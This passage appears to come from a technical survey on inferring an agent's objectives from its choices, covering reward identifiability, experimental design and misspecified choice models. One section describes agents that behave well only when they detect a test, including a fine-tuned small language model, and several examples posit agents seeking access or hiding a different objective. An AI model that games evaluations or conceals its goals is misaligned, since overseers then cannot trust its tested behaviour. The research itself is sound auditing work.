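| Wait | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Request access | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Work | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hand access back | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Its rank is 3, which is 2n − 1 for two states, so the two environments together distinguish the agent that values work from the agent that values access. If environment 2 were a copy of environment 1, the rank would be 2. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 while keeping the transitions the same also gives a rank of 3, but few investigators can change how much an agent discounts the future.

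Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If environment 2 granted 90% of requests, the rank would still be 3, but the second-smallest singular value of the matrix would fall from 0.30 to 0.028. The smallest is always zero because of the constant. Cao and colleagues point out that when the second-smallest value is small relative to the largest, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities lead to large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues also use this value to check the rank when the transition probabilities are estimated. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true rank is high enough whenever the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. With two actions (k = 2) and γ = 0.5, this limit equals ε, so confirming the rank this way requires transition estimates about eleven times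 as accurate if environment 2 grants 90% of requests.

The condition often holds in practice. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples, each with 18 states and five actions, and it held in all of them. It also held in a 100-square grid where the two environments differed only in how often the agent slipped in a random direction.

But some rewards are unidentifiable however many environments the investigator tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If a supervisor comes and goes on a fixed schedule, for example, the investigator can't tell from the agent's choices whether it likes being watched, just as with one-shot queries. To find out, the investigator would have to let the agent call the supervisor or send them away.

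An investigator may not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which shows whether every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in the first two environments also leads to optimal behaviour in a third. This is true exactly when observing the agent in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a grid with wind that the agent couldn't influence, the reward was never identifiable, but observations under four wind distributions were enough to compute optimal behaviour under others. An investigator who knows where developers will deploy an agent can therefore run the test for that environment alone.

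### Assumptions in place of environments

If the environment can't be changed, assumptions about the reward can make it identifiable. Kang describes the standard assumption in economics, due to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. The analyst assumes that the reward of one *anchor action* in each state is known, usually zero, and the choice probabilities then determine all the other rewards.

Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any set of choice probabilities is compatible with it. But the choice of anchor affects predictions in a new environment. If the analyst assumes that waiting and handing access back are both worth zero, the fitted rewards are −1 for a request and 2 for work, whichever agent produced the data. If the agent values access, the analyst will predict that it seldom makes requests that are sure to fail, when it actually makes them 73% of the time.

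The assumption that an agent's reward depends on only a few features can sometimes be checked. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that invests in response to productivity shocks it can't control. With 400 states and two environments, the matrix used to test identifiability had rank 552 instead of the required 799, so the reward was unidentifiable. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the corresponding matrix had full rank, 803, and the three weights could be identified exactly.

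Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study agents whose reward may change over time, so every step adds a new set of unknowns. Their first method assumes that the reward changes as seldom as possible. Working backwards from the deadline, it extends each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the choices, then starts another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. Their second method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, when the features are not known in advance. This problem is harder, so they solve an approximation. Both methods select simple explanations, and the first would count too few changes if the agent's reward changed more often than needed to explain its choices.

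### Choosing the next environment

The investigator can also choose environments one at a time, as with queries. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) start from a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected loss relative to an agent that knows the true reward, then pick the environment where that lowest loss is largest.

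Suppose the investigator thinks the agent is equally likely to value work or access. In the original environment the expected loss is zero, because the same policy is optimal for both objectives. If the environment refuses every request and the agent starts without access, always waiting loses 2 units if the agent values access, and always requesting loses 2 units if it values work. Every policy has an expected loss of 1, so the method picks this environment.

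In one of the mazes, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals. Repeating that maze would reveal only that goal, while new mazes chosen by the method reveal all three. The criterion ignores differences between rewards that don't affect optimal behaviour in any permitted environment. This saves effort when the aim is to train another agent. But an investigator may want to know whether an agent values access for its own sake. If no permitted environment could show this, the criterion would not indicate the problem.

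*Machine teaching* is the reverse problem, in which a teacher who knows the reward chooses examples from which a learner can infer it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, represent each possible course of action by its *discounted feature counts* μ, the total of each feature over all steps, with later steps counting less. They prove that if a second environment allows differences in μ outside the span of those in the first, feedback from the second can resolve some ambiguity about the reward that would remain even after unlimited feedback from the first. This is the spanning condition for one-shot queries, with courses of action in place of options.

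Their algorithm first chooses a small set of environments that together provide every available constraint on the reward, then chooses examples within them. In tests on 50 grid worlds, ten of them held out, it needed demonstrations in only 4.3 environments on average. The learned reward led to optimal behaviour in all the held-out grids, whereas a reward learned from the same number of randomly chosen examples did not. Unlike an investigator, the teacher knows the true reward and gives errorless examples. But an investigator can still compute which differences in μ each environment allows from the features and transition probabilities alone.

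### Fisher information for a planning agent

With linear rewards, the long-run value of an action is θ·μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) contains the discounted feature counts if the agent takes action a and then follows its best plan. A small change in the weights usually leaves the best plan unchanged, so it changes the Q-value in proportion to μ(s, a). For two actions, the Fisher information matrix is therefore

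M = Σ n(s) p(1 − p) ddᵀ,

where n(s) is the number of choices the investigator observes in state s. This is the formula for one-shot queries, except that d is now the difference between the two actions' discounted feature counts, which depends on the environment. For an agent that allows for its own future randomness, μ averages over the actions it will actually take.

Suppose the investigator knows that waiting and handing access back are worth zero, and wants to estimate the weights on work and on requests. The agent values work, and the investigator observes one choice in each state.

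| Environment | d without access (work, requests) | d with access (work, requests) | Determinant of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.0067 |
| Every request fails | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.0139 |
| The next action is the last | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.0206 |

By the D-criterion, the original environment requires about 1.8 times as many answers as the last-action environment for the same precision. When access lasts, working is so valuable that the agent almost never hands access back, so those choices reveal little about its objective.

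The investigator should also control where the agent starts. In one long run of the original environment, the agent would spend only about 4.5% of its steps without access, so it would rarely choose between waiting and requesting.

If the investigator doesn't know any of the rewards, M has unidentified directions for any single environment. Information from different environments adds up, and the total from two environments identifies the rewards up to an added constant exactly when Rolland and colleagues' rank test succeeds. As with one-shot queries, the best design depends on a guess of the weights. Here a wrong guess can also give the wrong plan, and the investigator has to solve a new planning problem for each guess and environment.

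### Several peaks in the likelihood

In general, the log-likelihood of a planning agent's choices is not concave in the reward weights. Suppose an agent can keep its current plan, worth 0, or ask to choose at the next step between one more broken rule, worth θ, and one fewer, worth −θ. The agent will pick the better option, so the choice is worth |θ| at the next step and 0.5|θ| now, with a discount factor of 0.5. If the agent asks for the choice 73.1% of the time, the log odds are 1, so θ = 2 and θ = −2 fit equally well. Their midpoint, θ = 0, predicts 50% and fits worse, so the log-likelihood is not concave.

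In this case, the agent's next choice would reveal the sign. Fitting the weights is still difficult in general. The value of the best plan is a maximum of linear functions of the weights, so every Q-value is convex. The log-probability of an action is one convex function of the weights minus another, so it can curve either way. The investigator should therefore run the fit from several starting points, as with mixtures of agents.

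Kang describes an alternative by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller that avoids the problem. It first estimates the choice probabilities in each state, then subtracts their logarithms to get the differences in Q-values. Given the transition probabilities and an anchor action, the rewards follow from linear equations. However, the method needs many observations of every action in every state. If the agent never takes an action in some state, that action's estimated probability there is zero, and the logarithm is negative infinity.

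### Wrong discounting and wrong dynamics

All these methods assume that the analyst knows how the agent discounts the future and what outcomes it expects from its actions. In a single environment, a wrong discount factor can fit the choices perfectly. The agent that values work has a true γ of 0.5. The table shows the rewards an analyst would infer for this agent if the analyst correctly assumes that waiting and handing access back are worth zero.

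| Assumed γ | Reward for a request | Reward for a step of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −2.2 | 0.8 |

An analyst who assumes γ = 0, meaning that the agent ignores future rewards, concludes that the agent likes requesting access, when it actually dislikes requests and makes them only for the work that follows. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make the same assumption.

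Some agents have no constant discount factor. Behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting fits people better than exponential discounting does. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example in which a reward t steps ahead counts 1/(1 + t) as much as a reward now. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. Beforehand, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers to buy. After it has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home. An analyst who assumed a constant discount factor could explain this behaviour only as a mistake or as a sign that the agent enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents with non-exponential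 discounting, observed behaviour is in general not enough to determine the optimal policy, even if the analyst knows how they discount.

An agent's false beliefs about the dynamics cause similar errors, because its choices depend on what it expects to happen, which may differ from what does happen. Suppose that the agent that values work thinks only 60% of its requests will succeed, while the analyst assumes that it expects all of them to. The agent then requests access with probability 0.531 instead of 0.622, and the analyst infers that a request carries a penalty of 1.75 instead of 1. Unknown biases in how the agent plans have a similar effect.

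A second environment can expose these mistakes. If the agent knows that every request will fail, the log odds of a request equal its immediate reward, whatever the discount factor. The true value is −1, but the analyst who assumed γ = 0 would predict 0.5, the one who assumed γ = 0.9 would predict −2.2, and the one who misjudged the agent's expectations would predict −1.75.

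## When the answers do not follow the logit model

Maximum likelihood returns a set of weights whether or not the agent follows the logit model. Suppose the agent accepts a query with true probability P, and the model gives that answer probability p. The expected log-likelihood of one answer is P log p + (1 − P) log(1 − p). This equals a constant, which the weights don't affect, minus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

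KL(P‖p) = P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when p = P and positive otherwise. With plenty of data, the fit therefore settles on the weights θ* with the smallest average divergence, where each query counts in proportion to its share of the answers. If the logit model is right, θ* equals the true weights for any set of queries that identifies them. If it is wrong, θ* is a compromise that depends on what the investigator asked.

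### One agent, several prices

Suppose the agent has weights (1, −2) and β = 1, but in one query out of five it ignores the options and tosses a coin. Its probability of acceptance is then 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the logit probability. It accepts query A 68.5% of the time, B 19.5% of the time, and an offer of five extra tasks 89.5% of the time. An investigator who knows nothing about the coin fits the logit model:

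| Queries | Fitted weights | Tasks per broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.78, −1.42) | 1.8 |
| Five extra tasks, and B | (0.43, −1.42) | 3.3 |
| A, B and five extra tasks, equally often | (0.46, −1.42) | 3.1 |
| The same three, with A nine times as often as five extra tasks | (0.62, −1.42) | 2.3 |
| B and C | (0.71, −1.42) | 2.0 |

The true price is two tasks in every row. The coin makes the agent refuse five extra tasks about one time in ten, and the logit model can fit these refusals only by giving each task a low value. B and C give the right price because the agent is indifferent in query C, and a fair coin does not change a choice probability of one half. Prices measured near indifference are less sensitive to mistakes about the noise, though a coin that favoured acceptance would distort them too.

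*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) calls a fitted quantity well-specified if its value does not depend on how the explanatory variables are distributed, which here means the choice of queries does not affect it. An investigator can test this by fitting the weights separately to small offers and to large ones and comparing the results.

### The sandwich covariance

A wrong model also invalidates the usual standard errors. Near θ*, the gradient of the log-likelihood is approximately linear. Setting it to zero at the estimate θ̂ gives

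θ̂ − θ* ≈ J⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*),

where J is the expected value of −H at θ*. If V is the covariance matrix of the gradient, the covariance of the estimate is approximately

J⁻¹ V J⁻¹.

The formula J⁻¹VJ⁻¹ is called the *sandwich estimator* because V sits between two copies of J⁻¹, like ham between slices of bread (University of Minnesota lecture notes). When the model is right, V and J both equal the Fisher information M, and the formula reduces to M⁻¹. For pairs, the investigator can estimate J by Σ p̂(1 − p̂)ddᵀ and V by Σ (y − p̂)²ddᵀ.

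The sandwich describes the uncertainty about θ*, which may be far from the agent's weights. In the third row of the table, the sandwich standard error of the task weight is only 6% larger than the usual one, but the price is more than 50% too high. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009) argues more generally that if the model is nearly right, the correction is hardly needed, and if it is badly wrong, the parameters are probably meaningless except as a description of the data. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, treat a gap between the two kinds of standard error as a symptom of a wrong model. But a gap of 6% would be easy to overlook, so a small gap is only weak evidence that the model is right.

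### Queries that can expose a wrong model

A more direct test compares the observed acceptance frequency f of each query with the fitted probability p. If query i has nᵢ answers, the *Pearson statistic* is

X² = Σ nᵢ(fᵢ − pᵢ)² / [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

If the model is right and no expected count is too small, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For pairs, the degrees of freedom equal the number of different queries minus the number of weights. With A, B and the offer of five extra tasks, there is one degree of freedom. The investigator then needs about 325 answers to each query for an 80% chance of detecting the coin tosses at the 5% level.

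The D-optimal pair, B and C, leaves no degrees of freedom for checking the model. The D-criterion measures only precision within the logit model, and the queries that best test that model may add almost nothing to precision. At weights (1, −2), an offer of ten extra tasks scores 0.03 in the equivalence theorem, where a query needs more than 2 to improve the design. Under the logit model, the agent would refuse about one in 22,000 such offers, while the coin-tossing agent refuses one in ten. If the coin-tossing agent were asked 20 times, it would refuse at least once with probability 88%. It is therefore worth including a few queries whose answers seem obvious.

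### What pairwise data reveal about a labeller

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the corresponding result for reward models. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model minimises the divergence from the labeller's true choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data set.

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the model holds exactly. Suppose that for each prompt, the winning response is drawn from a distribution p₊ and the losing one independently from p₋. The odds that y beats y′ are then p₊(y)p₋(y′) to p₊(y′)p₋(y), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with utility log(p₊/p₋). If developers produce the winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent, and they warn that the model may not fit.

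One simulation altered a set of choice probabilities so that no utilities could reproduce them under a Bradley-Terry model, but kept the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted utilities were about as close to that model's utilities as when the choices followed the model. But the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the choices followed the model. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of the closest model more precise, but does not remove the error that comes from that model being wrong.

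### Near-duplicate options

The logit rule implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which, as Pitis notes, fails for similar options. Suppose the agent chooses among its current plan, the new plan from A, and a copy of the new plan with the tasks in a different order. If it regards the two new plans as one, it still keeps the current plan 26.9% of the time and splits the other 73.1% between the new plans. The logit rule predicts 15.5% for the current plan. An investigator who fitted the logit model to these answers would estimate the value of a task at 0.31 instead of 1.

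ε-greedy, a common exploration rule in reinforcement learning, breaks the same condition. An agent that picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the best option picks the better of two plans 19 times as often as the worse one. If a third plan better than both is added, the agent picks the original two equally often.

An investigator can test for this failure by offering two options alone, then with a third, and checking whether the odds between those two change. Queries with only two options can't reveal it. Anyone planning to use larger queries so that fewer answers are needed should run this test first, and leave out near-duplicate options if the odds change.

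### Cyclic preferences

Suppose the agent picks poem 1 over poem 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, each 80% of the time. No utilities can produce these choices. If the investigator asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted logit model assigns the poems equal utilities and predicts that the agent will pick each poem in a pair 50% of the time.

If utilities exist and the logit rule holds, the log odds around any loop add up to zero, because each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Here they add up to 3 × 1.39 = 4.16. With 50 answers to each pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.61, so the test is decisive. A nonzero sum can also occur when the choices follow a consistent ranking with a different noise curve, so showing a true cycle also requires checking that the majority choices form a loop.

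A design without loops cannot detect any of this. If the investigator asks only about 1 against 2 and 2 against 3, the logit model fits perfectly but predicts that the agent will pick 1 over 3 about 94% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The D-optimal design for options with widely spaced utilities is a path, which has no loops, so the investigator should add at least a few comparisons that create them.

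### Noise that varies by query

An agent may be more erratic on some queries than others, perhaps because those queries are longer or harder to understand. Suppose β is 1 for query A but 0.5 whenever a plan involves breaking a rule. The log odds are then 1 for A and −1 for B, so fitting these two gives weights of (1, −1), meaning that one task makes up for one broken rule. The fitted model predicts that the agent will accept C 73% of the time, but the agent accepts it 50% of the time, so adding C reveals the error. The investigator can then fit a separate β for each kind of query, if enough queries of each kind are available.

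Robust standard errors do not solve this problem. Stata's *Two faces of misspecification in maximum likelihood* explains that noise with unequal variance leaves the estimates consistent in linear regression but makes them inconsistent in nonlinear models unless the analyst models the noise.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set β separately for every answer. A language model estimates the probability D that the answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and β falls from near 1 to near 0 as D rises past a threshold. They built training data in which the biased response usually won, by default three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased response more often than models trained without it.

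This method suits developers who already know which answers count as mistakes. It is risky when the agent's objective is unknown, because a judge that expects the agent to dislike breaking rules may discount answers that show it doesn't.

### An agent that is still learning

If the agent learns during the questioning, its early and late answers reflect different estimates of what is good for it. Suppose it gives broken rules a weight of 0 in the first half and −2 in the second. It then accepts B 50% of the time in the first half and 12% in the second. The pooled frequency is 31%, which gives a weight of −0.80 that describes neither half.

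*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks over time. An observer can find nearly optimal actions by copying this learner's last action, but no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function, because different rewards can lead to the same sequence of actions. The second kind follows the logit rule, with reward estimates that converge to the true rewards. An observer who knows β can recover these rewards from the learner's choice frequencies, given a normalisation.

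The investigator can test for learning by repeating the same few queries in every batch and comparing the answer frequencies across batches. This is especially important in adaptive designs, where the early queries differ from the late ones, so a change in the agent can look like a difference between queries. If the investigator can restart the agent from the same state before each query, the agent cannot learn from earlier ones.

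### Assuming too high a β

If the weights can take any size, a wrong β only rescales them. It causes more serious errors when a prior or a list of hypotheses fixes their size. Suppose the investigator uses only query B to compare the true weights (1, −2) with (1, 0), under which the agent doesn't care about rules. At the true β of 1, the agent accepts 12% of the time.

| Assumed β | Odds against the true weights after one acceptance | Average log-likelihood gain for the true weights, per answer |
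|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 202 to 1 | −0.02 |

A refusal can favour the true weights by at most 2 to 1. If the investigator sets β three times too high, the occasional acceptance outweighs all the refusals, and more data makes the investigator more confident in the wrong answer. Setting β three times too low still leads to the right answer but requires more data.

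*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks. Assuming β = 1 for much noisier agents led to poor reward estimates, whereas underestimating β did little harm. The paper also proves that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, but if the agent never errs, the true reward remains a maximum likelihood estimate at any assumed β.

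They recommend erring toward a low β when interpreting answers, but a low β can still lead to poor query selection. In one of their tests, the default β understated how reliable comparisons were, and using the correct value to choose the type of query made a large difference.

### Agents that hardly ever err

A nearly deterministic agent has a very large β. Suppose the investigator knows that a task is worth one unit and offers the agent some number of extra tasks for one extra broken rule, and that the agent is indifferent at two tasks. At β = 10, its answer to the two-task offer carries Fisher information of 25 about the weight on broken rules. This falls to 0.66 at 2.5 tasks and 0.005 at three. For the usual agent with β = 1, the three figures are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.20.

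As the noise goes to zero, the Fisher information becomes zero except at exact ties, and each answer gives only an inequality, θ·d ≥ 0 for an acceptance and θ·d ≤ 0 for a refusal. Repeating a query then adds nothing, and the answers are always separated unless the queries are ties.

Fisher information is a poor guide here, but the investigator can use binary search. If the number of tasks that offsets one broken rule lies between zero and eight, the answer to each well-chosen offer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to a width of 0.008. Reaching a standard error that small with the β = 1 agent would take more than 60,000 answers to query C. Fine steps require fractional tasks or larger bundles, such as 17 tasks for eight broken rules, and using bundles this way assumes linear utility. A single mistaken answer can send the search to the wrong half of the range, so the investigator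 should repeat the search with reworded offers.

### Decisions under uncertainty

The investigator can also create near-ties by making outcomes uncertain. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack, q, is at least c. The value of q at which the doctor starts treating therefore reveals c, even though the doctor makes no random errors.

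If every test were conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1. All doctors would then make the same decisions, whatever their c, and no number of observations could distinguish them.

To estimate c within ε, the observer needs at least one patient with q just below c and one just above. If q has a probability density of at least g near c, the chance that m patients all miss one of these intervals is at most exp(−gεm). Requiring this to be at most δ/2 on each side gives

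m ≥ log(2/δ)/(gε).

If q is uniform between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

For an errorless version of the example agent, the investigator could offer one extra task with a probability q of breaking a rule. The expected utility is 1 − 2q, so the agent accepts up to q = 0.5. An agent with a weight of −4 on broken rules would accept only up to q = 0.25. With q equal to 0 or 1, both agents give the same answers.

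The method also works for some agents that decide badly. For example, a hurried doctor may use only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies with q calculated from those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the theorem needs a further smoothness condition, and the number of decisions it guarantees to be sufficient grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

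In every case, the observer must know the probabilities the decision rests on, because beliefs and utilities can offset each other.

### Separating an objective from irrationality

Laidlaw and Russell restrict how the agent can go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) impose no such restriction in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. Even an observer who knows the behaviour perfectly cannot tell from it which reward function the agent has, because every reward function produces that behaviour when paired with some planner.

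Three such divisions fit any agent:

- It has no preferences, and its planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- It is rewarded for exactly the actions it takes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It is penalised for exactly those actions, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

More environments do not help, because each description covers the agent's behaviour in all of them. Preferring the simplest description, the natural tie-breaker, does little to help either. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. A program for any of these three divisions needs only a description of the behaviour plus a few lines, so in any reasonable programming language it is nearly as short as the shortest possible one. Reversing the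 signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines. An agent that competently pursues R is therefore about as simple to describe as one that has the reward −R and acts against it just as competently.

They then argue that the division people would find reasonable is much more complex than these, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. This step is less secure, because a long description can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, and the difficulty of finding that description doesn't show that a shorter one exists. For a simple artificial agent, "maximises points, with some noise" may well be the shortest program. But the result about reversed signs does not depend on this step, so simplicity alone still cannot determine whether the agent likes or dislikes breaking rules.

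The ambiguity affects conclusions about what the agent wants and what it would do if it became more competent. It doesn't affect predictions of the agent's current behaviour, since all the divisions imply the same behaviour.

### Assumptions, known goals and other evidence

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, which behaviour alone cannot supply. The logit model makes one by assuming that β is positive, which excludes the reversed agent by definition. Weaker assumptions may be enough. For example, to learn the sign of a weight, the investigator only needs to assume that the agent picks the better option more often than not.

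Researchers can test such an assumption on tasks with a known goal. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated agents four known reward functions, collected five responses for each, and fitted β. With this fitted β, they inferred unknown rewards almost as accurately as with the true β. In a study of seven people, fitting β also improved the reward estimates when the task was hard to demonstrate.

They also simulated agents with systematic biases. For short-sighted agents, the fitted β was similar across reward functions and improved the results. For agents that overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the fitted β varied between reward functions and gave no improvement over the default. A β fitted to known goals may therefore not carry over to unknown ones. The investigator can check this by calibrating on several known goals, but must also be sure that the agent pursues them, because a trained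 agent may collect points on request while having a different objective of its own.

Evidence can also come from outside the agent's choices. Training records show which behaviour developers rewarded, and the agent's internal computations may show whether it represents an outcome as good before choosing it. Interpreting this evidence requires different assumptions from those used to interpret the choices, so a conclusion that both support is more credible.

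### Agents that detect a test

All the methods so far assume that the agent chooses the same way during questioning as elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops this assumption and allows the agent's behaviour to depend on a signal z that is correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. Santos-Grueiro proves that a finite set of behavioural tests then cannot uniquely identify the agent's objective. Good behaviour in the tests shows only that the agent is one of many that behave well when tested.

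The logit model shows why. Let z be 1 in a test and 0 otherwise, and let the agent's weights be θ + zφ. Asking a query creates a test, so z equals 1 in every permitted query. Because z never varies, the answers determine only the sum θ + φ. An agent with θ = (1, −2) and φ = (0, 0) gives the same answers as one with θ = (1, 0) and φ = (0, −2), which cares about rules only when tested. Both follow the logit model perfectly during the test, so no goodness-of-fit check can distinguish them.

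Santos-Grueiro built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but not reliably when the signal was implicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how common such models are. The dependence on z also need not be strategic, because a model that has merely overfitted to the style of tests can give the same answers as one that hides its objective.

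To separate θ from φ, the investigator needs choices with z = 0, which come from queries the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use. Varying how obvious the test is can reveal that the agent responds to the signal, but if the answers stay the same, the agent may still have recognised every version as a test.

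## Recovering utilities from language models' choices

A language model can answer thousands of queries in an hour, and several research groups have fitted utilities to these answers. The fits are often good, but it is less clear whether they measure preferences, because a model's answer also depends on the order of the options, their labels and the format of the question.

### Utilities for 500 outcomes

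Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each query, they showed a model two of these descriptions, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer. They tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, usually sending each prompt ten times, and showed each pair in both orders.

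The outcomes have no features, so each has its own utility. Mazeika and colleagues use Thurstone's Gaussian model, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each outcome:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The separate variances allow choices about some outcomes to be noisier than choices about others, which a logit model with one β does not.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. The largest models' preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. In a looser test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

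The most widely quoted results are exchange rates. For N units of some good, the researchers fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b and find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. This method implies that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. If two goods have the same slope a, the natural logarithm of the exchange rate is the difference in b divided by a. With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in b gives an exchange rate of about ten, and an error of 0.35 in that difference roughly doubles or halves the rate.

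### Close utilities and few comparisons

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the model. They then look for pairs they have not yet asked about whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have both appeared in few comparisons. They query a batch of these, refit and repeat. This gave more accurate utilities than random pairs for the same number of queries.

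The rule resembles D-optimal selection, which scores a pair by p(1 − p)V, where p is the predicted probability of choosing one option over the other and V is the current variance of the estimated utility difference. p(1 − p) is large when the options' mean utilities are close, and V is usually large when the options have appeared in few comparisons.

The count of comparisons is only a rough substitute for V, however. In a well-connected set of outcomes, V is roughly proportional to 1/n(x) + 1/n(y), where n is the number of comparisons each outcome has had. Two outcomes with ten comparisons each have the same total as one with a single comparison and one with 19, but V is about five times as large for the second pair. The rule also ignores the fitted variances, which determine whether a gap of one unit is almost a tie, as it is between two noisy outcomes, or a clear preference, as it is between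 two stable ones. Calculating V for every pair requires inverting a matrix with 499 rows, which takes less than a second, so there is little reason not to use the exact score.

In an optional last step, the researchers use the fitted model to label pairs that the agent was never asked about, wherever the model is confident enough, and then refit with these labels included. The added labels should be left out of the Fisher information because they come from the fit, not the agent, and counting them would shrink the standard errors without any new evidence.

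### A posterior over a trained objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer this known reward from what the models wrote. For each prompt, they took one text from the trained model and one from the original model, and treated the trained model's text as chosen over the original's. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a Gaussian prior, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features.

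The method can recover the reward R even though nobody asked these models to choose between two texts. With a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model, ideal training multiplies the original probability of a text y by exp(R(y)/λ), up to a constant for each prompt. If someone sees two texts, y and y′, and knows that one came from the original model and the other from the trained model, the odds that y came from the trained model are the trained-to-original probability ratio of y divided by that of y′. This equals exp((R(y) − R(y′))/λ), which is the logit rule with λ as the unknown scale. In practice, training stops short of the ideal, and the features may not be able to express the reward.

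Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The log determinant of the posterior covariance fell in every round. In one comparison, it was −196 with a single round and −897 with the sequential method. When they trained the original model on the reward from round one, it produced repetitive, broken text that avoided toxic words. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. On a second task, helpfulness, the fitted reward predicted 72.5% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion.

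They present the shrinking determinant as evidence that the objective is becoming identifiable, but their approximation would shrink it even if the objective were unidentifiable. They assume a diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the weights as uncorrelated. In the best-fitting approximation of this kind, the variance of a weight is roughly one over the corresponding diagonal entry of the true posterior's inverse covariance, and that entry keeps growing with more data even when the weight is part of an unidentified direction. For the agent that may value tasks or approval, with a standard normal prior on each weight and 100 answers to each of queries A, B and C, the diagonal approximation gives the approval weight a standard deviation of 0.13, while the correct value is about 0.6. With more answers, the approximate standard deviation falls to zero, but the correct one never goes below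 0.58.

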